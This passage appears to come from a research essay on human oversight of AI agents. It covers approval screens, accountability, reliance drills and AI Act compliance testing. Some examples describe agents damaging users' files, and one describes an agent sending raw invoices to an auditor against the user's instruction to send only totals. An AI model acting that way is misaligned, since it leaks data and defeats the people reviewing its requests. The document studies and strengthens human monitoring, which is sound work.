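People approve some requests carelessly because the requests contain so little information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval requests in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents causing trouble with people's files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request did not show what the command would do. A short, routine-looking command can start a script whose contents the user never sees.

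Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether better information helps. In one of their examples, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file has an ordinary name, so a reviewer can detect the problem only by knowing what went into the file.

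Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful, on one of four screens. The simplest screen briefly described the action, and another added its exact details. A third also showed the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fullest showed the same facts as the log but explained how they were connected, for example that an attachment came from the raw invoices.

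Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested another way of adding information to the screen. They asked 240 people whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right 75 per cent of the time. Half saw only the AI's overall verdict. The others also saw two separate verdicts, one based on the car's photographs and one on its specifications. The table gives the same index of discrimination as before for both experiments.

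| Study | What people saw | Harmful or wrong output refused | Sound output refused | Discrimination index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Exact details | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Instructions and full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Same facts, connected | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 |
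| Mishra and colleagues | Overall verdict | 41.9% | 30.2% | 0.31 |
| Mishra and colleagues | Overall and separate verdicts | 35.8% | 25.3% | 0.30 |

In the approval experiment, people became stricter but also better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. In the car experiment, the extra verdicts only made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. They treated agreement between the photographs and the specifications as proof, although Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the AI was equally likely to be right whether or not the two agreed. When the two verdicts conflicted, people did not change their decisions.

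The results probably differ because Hossain and colleagues' screen added facts about the action, which people could compare with the user's instructions, while the screen for people judging cars added more of the AI's opinions. This suggests that the insurer could show where the files would go and what they contain, and leave out the agent's assurances that the transfer is safe.

The approval experiment was small and exploratory, and the gain from connecting the facts rather than just listing them could be due to chance. The median decision also took longer with the fullest screen, 33 seconds compared with 16 for the short description, so a supervisor would need about 22 minutes for forty requests instead of 11. That fits within his hour, though real medical files would take longer to read than the experiment's short scenarios.

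Replacing the shortest screen with the fullest cut wrongful approvals by more than half, from 55 to 24 per cent, compared with a cut of about a third for the best briefing in Skitka's experiment. The tasks differ too much to rank the two approaches, but an employer who can afford only one improvement should consider a better screen before a course.

### Who answers for mistakes

Employers also try to make people careful by holding them accountable. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those the researchers held accountable.

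By contrast, when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed accountability on some of the professional pilots in simulated flights, it had no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for their own performance double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Pilots are already responsible for their passengers' lives, so an experimenter's demands may have added little to the accountability they felt.

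This fits Skitka's results with students, which hint that ethics training might help by making overseers feel responsible for the outcome. But the researchers found the link among pilots only after the experiment, by comparing pilots who also differed in other ways. Conscientious pilots may feel accountable and also check their instruments, even if the feeling doesn't cause the checking.

Accountability can also become a way of shifting blame, and the EDPS warns against using overseers as scapegoats when a system fails. If someone misses a critical alert, it says, the organisation should ask why the system produced more alerts than a person could manage. Overseers may also hesitate to overrule a machine for fear of the consequences if it turns out to be right. The insurer could reduce both problems by holding its supervisor accountable for whether he opened the attachment, which he controls,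 rather than for whether a leak followed.

Another option is to have a second person check each decision, which the EDPS recommends for critical cases. The second person can review the first one's decision, or both can decide without seeing each other's answers. Suppose two supervisors each stop 24 per cent of harmful requests and their misses are unrelated. Together they would stop 42 per cent, or 21 of 50 instead of 12. They would also refuse about 38 harmless requests instead of 19, and cost twice as much. But if both skip attachments with dull labels, they will miss the same requests, and the second supervisor will add almost nothing.

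### Planted errors and compulsory tests

An employer can test whether any of these measures works by planting errors. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes doing this routinely. In a reliance drill, an organisation deliberately makes an AI system's output worse and checks whether people follow bad advice on problems they would solve better alone. The fake requests suggested earlier for the insurer's queue would be one example.

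The organisers of a drill first choose an error that is serious but not too obvious, then assess what could happen if nobody catches it. Afterwards, they correct any harm and explain the exercise to staff. People who missed the error get a warning, and those who keep missing errors go on a course. Hunter and colleagues compare this to the fake scam emails that companies send to test their employees.

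A false diagnosis used in a drill could reach a patient, and staff may become anxious about being tricked, reject too much good advice, or switch to AI tools that their employer doesn't monitor. In settings where a mistake could be catastrophic, such as nuclear command, Hunter and colleagues would confine drills to a separate training environment.

In airport security, software inserts images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans at unpredictable moments and tells screeners at once whether they caught them. The EDPS recommends this approach for overseers, but gives no figures on how much it improves their performance.

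Nobody appears to have published a trial of whether reliance drills improve overseers' later decisions. Anthropic's test with a planted command is the closest large one, and it measured vigilance without trying to raise it. Drills are still useful for measuring vigilance, particularly a team's. If the insurer planted five harmful requests a month for each of its 60 supervisors, the 300 results would show the team's detection rate to within about six percentage points. The margin would be somewhat wider if some supervisors were much better than others. Five results would give only a very rough estimate of one supervisor's detection rate. As in the practice session, some planted requests should be harmless ones that look alarming.

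While the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, some researchers wanted it to require tests of human oversight. In a policy brief for ZEW, a German economic research institute, Walter (2023) argued that the Act should require tests of whether oversight is feasible and effective, and that nobody should rely on oversight that fails them. An article in The Parliament Magazine went further and called for randomised trials as part of pre-release checks on high-risk systems. If overseers could not prevent a system's biases, its owner would not be allowed to use it in that form. The article cited an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

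The Act's articles on oversight contain no such requirement and set no minimum detection rate. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) says it remains hard to define when oversight is effective, or when overseers understand a system's limits well enough. A trial for each system would be expensive, and its results might not hold once the software or the workload changed. Regular drills would be cheaper and would test overseers under their actual working conditions.

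### Training as a complement or a substitute

Training and good working conditions can make each other more effective. The EDPS lists ethical training, clearly defined roles and a workplace culture of responsibility among the things that give overseers the right intentions. In the earlier calculation, an ethics course let the supervisor stop 13.5 harmful requests instead of 12. Suppose a shorter queue and a better screen doubled the share he notices, from 40 to 80 per cent. He would then stop 24 without the course and 27 with it, so the course would prevent twice as many leaks as before, though it would prevent none if his manager forbade him to refuse requests.

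Training can also improve working conditions. In Iraq, soldiers' own leaders taught part of their training. A manager who taught part of the insurer's course could tell supervisors, in front of their colleagues, that they may let the queue grow while they read an attachment.

However, a course is the cheapest measure an organisation can point to. Two hours of online ethics training a year for 60 supervisors takes 120 working hours, while halving their workload would mean hiring another 60 people, or roughly 100,000 hours a year. An insurer under pressure to show that it takes oversight seriously therefore has an obvious reason to choose the course and leave workloads unchanged. The AI Act lists authority and support alongside training, but an organisation can document that supervisors completed a course much more easily than it can prove that they felt free to refuse.

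A record of ethics training could also protect an employer in court after a leak, as with harassment training in American companies, by making it look as if the supervisor had ignored what he was taught. Ethics training would then leave him worse off without making customers any safer.

There is little direct evidence on how often training displaces better measures. Researchers could track whether organisations that introduce a course also change workloads, targets and the right to refuse. Meanwhile, a regulator or a board could ask for drill results and the number of requests each overseer handles per hour, as well as training certificates. An employer that bought a course instead of improving conditions would find those figures harder to produce.
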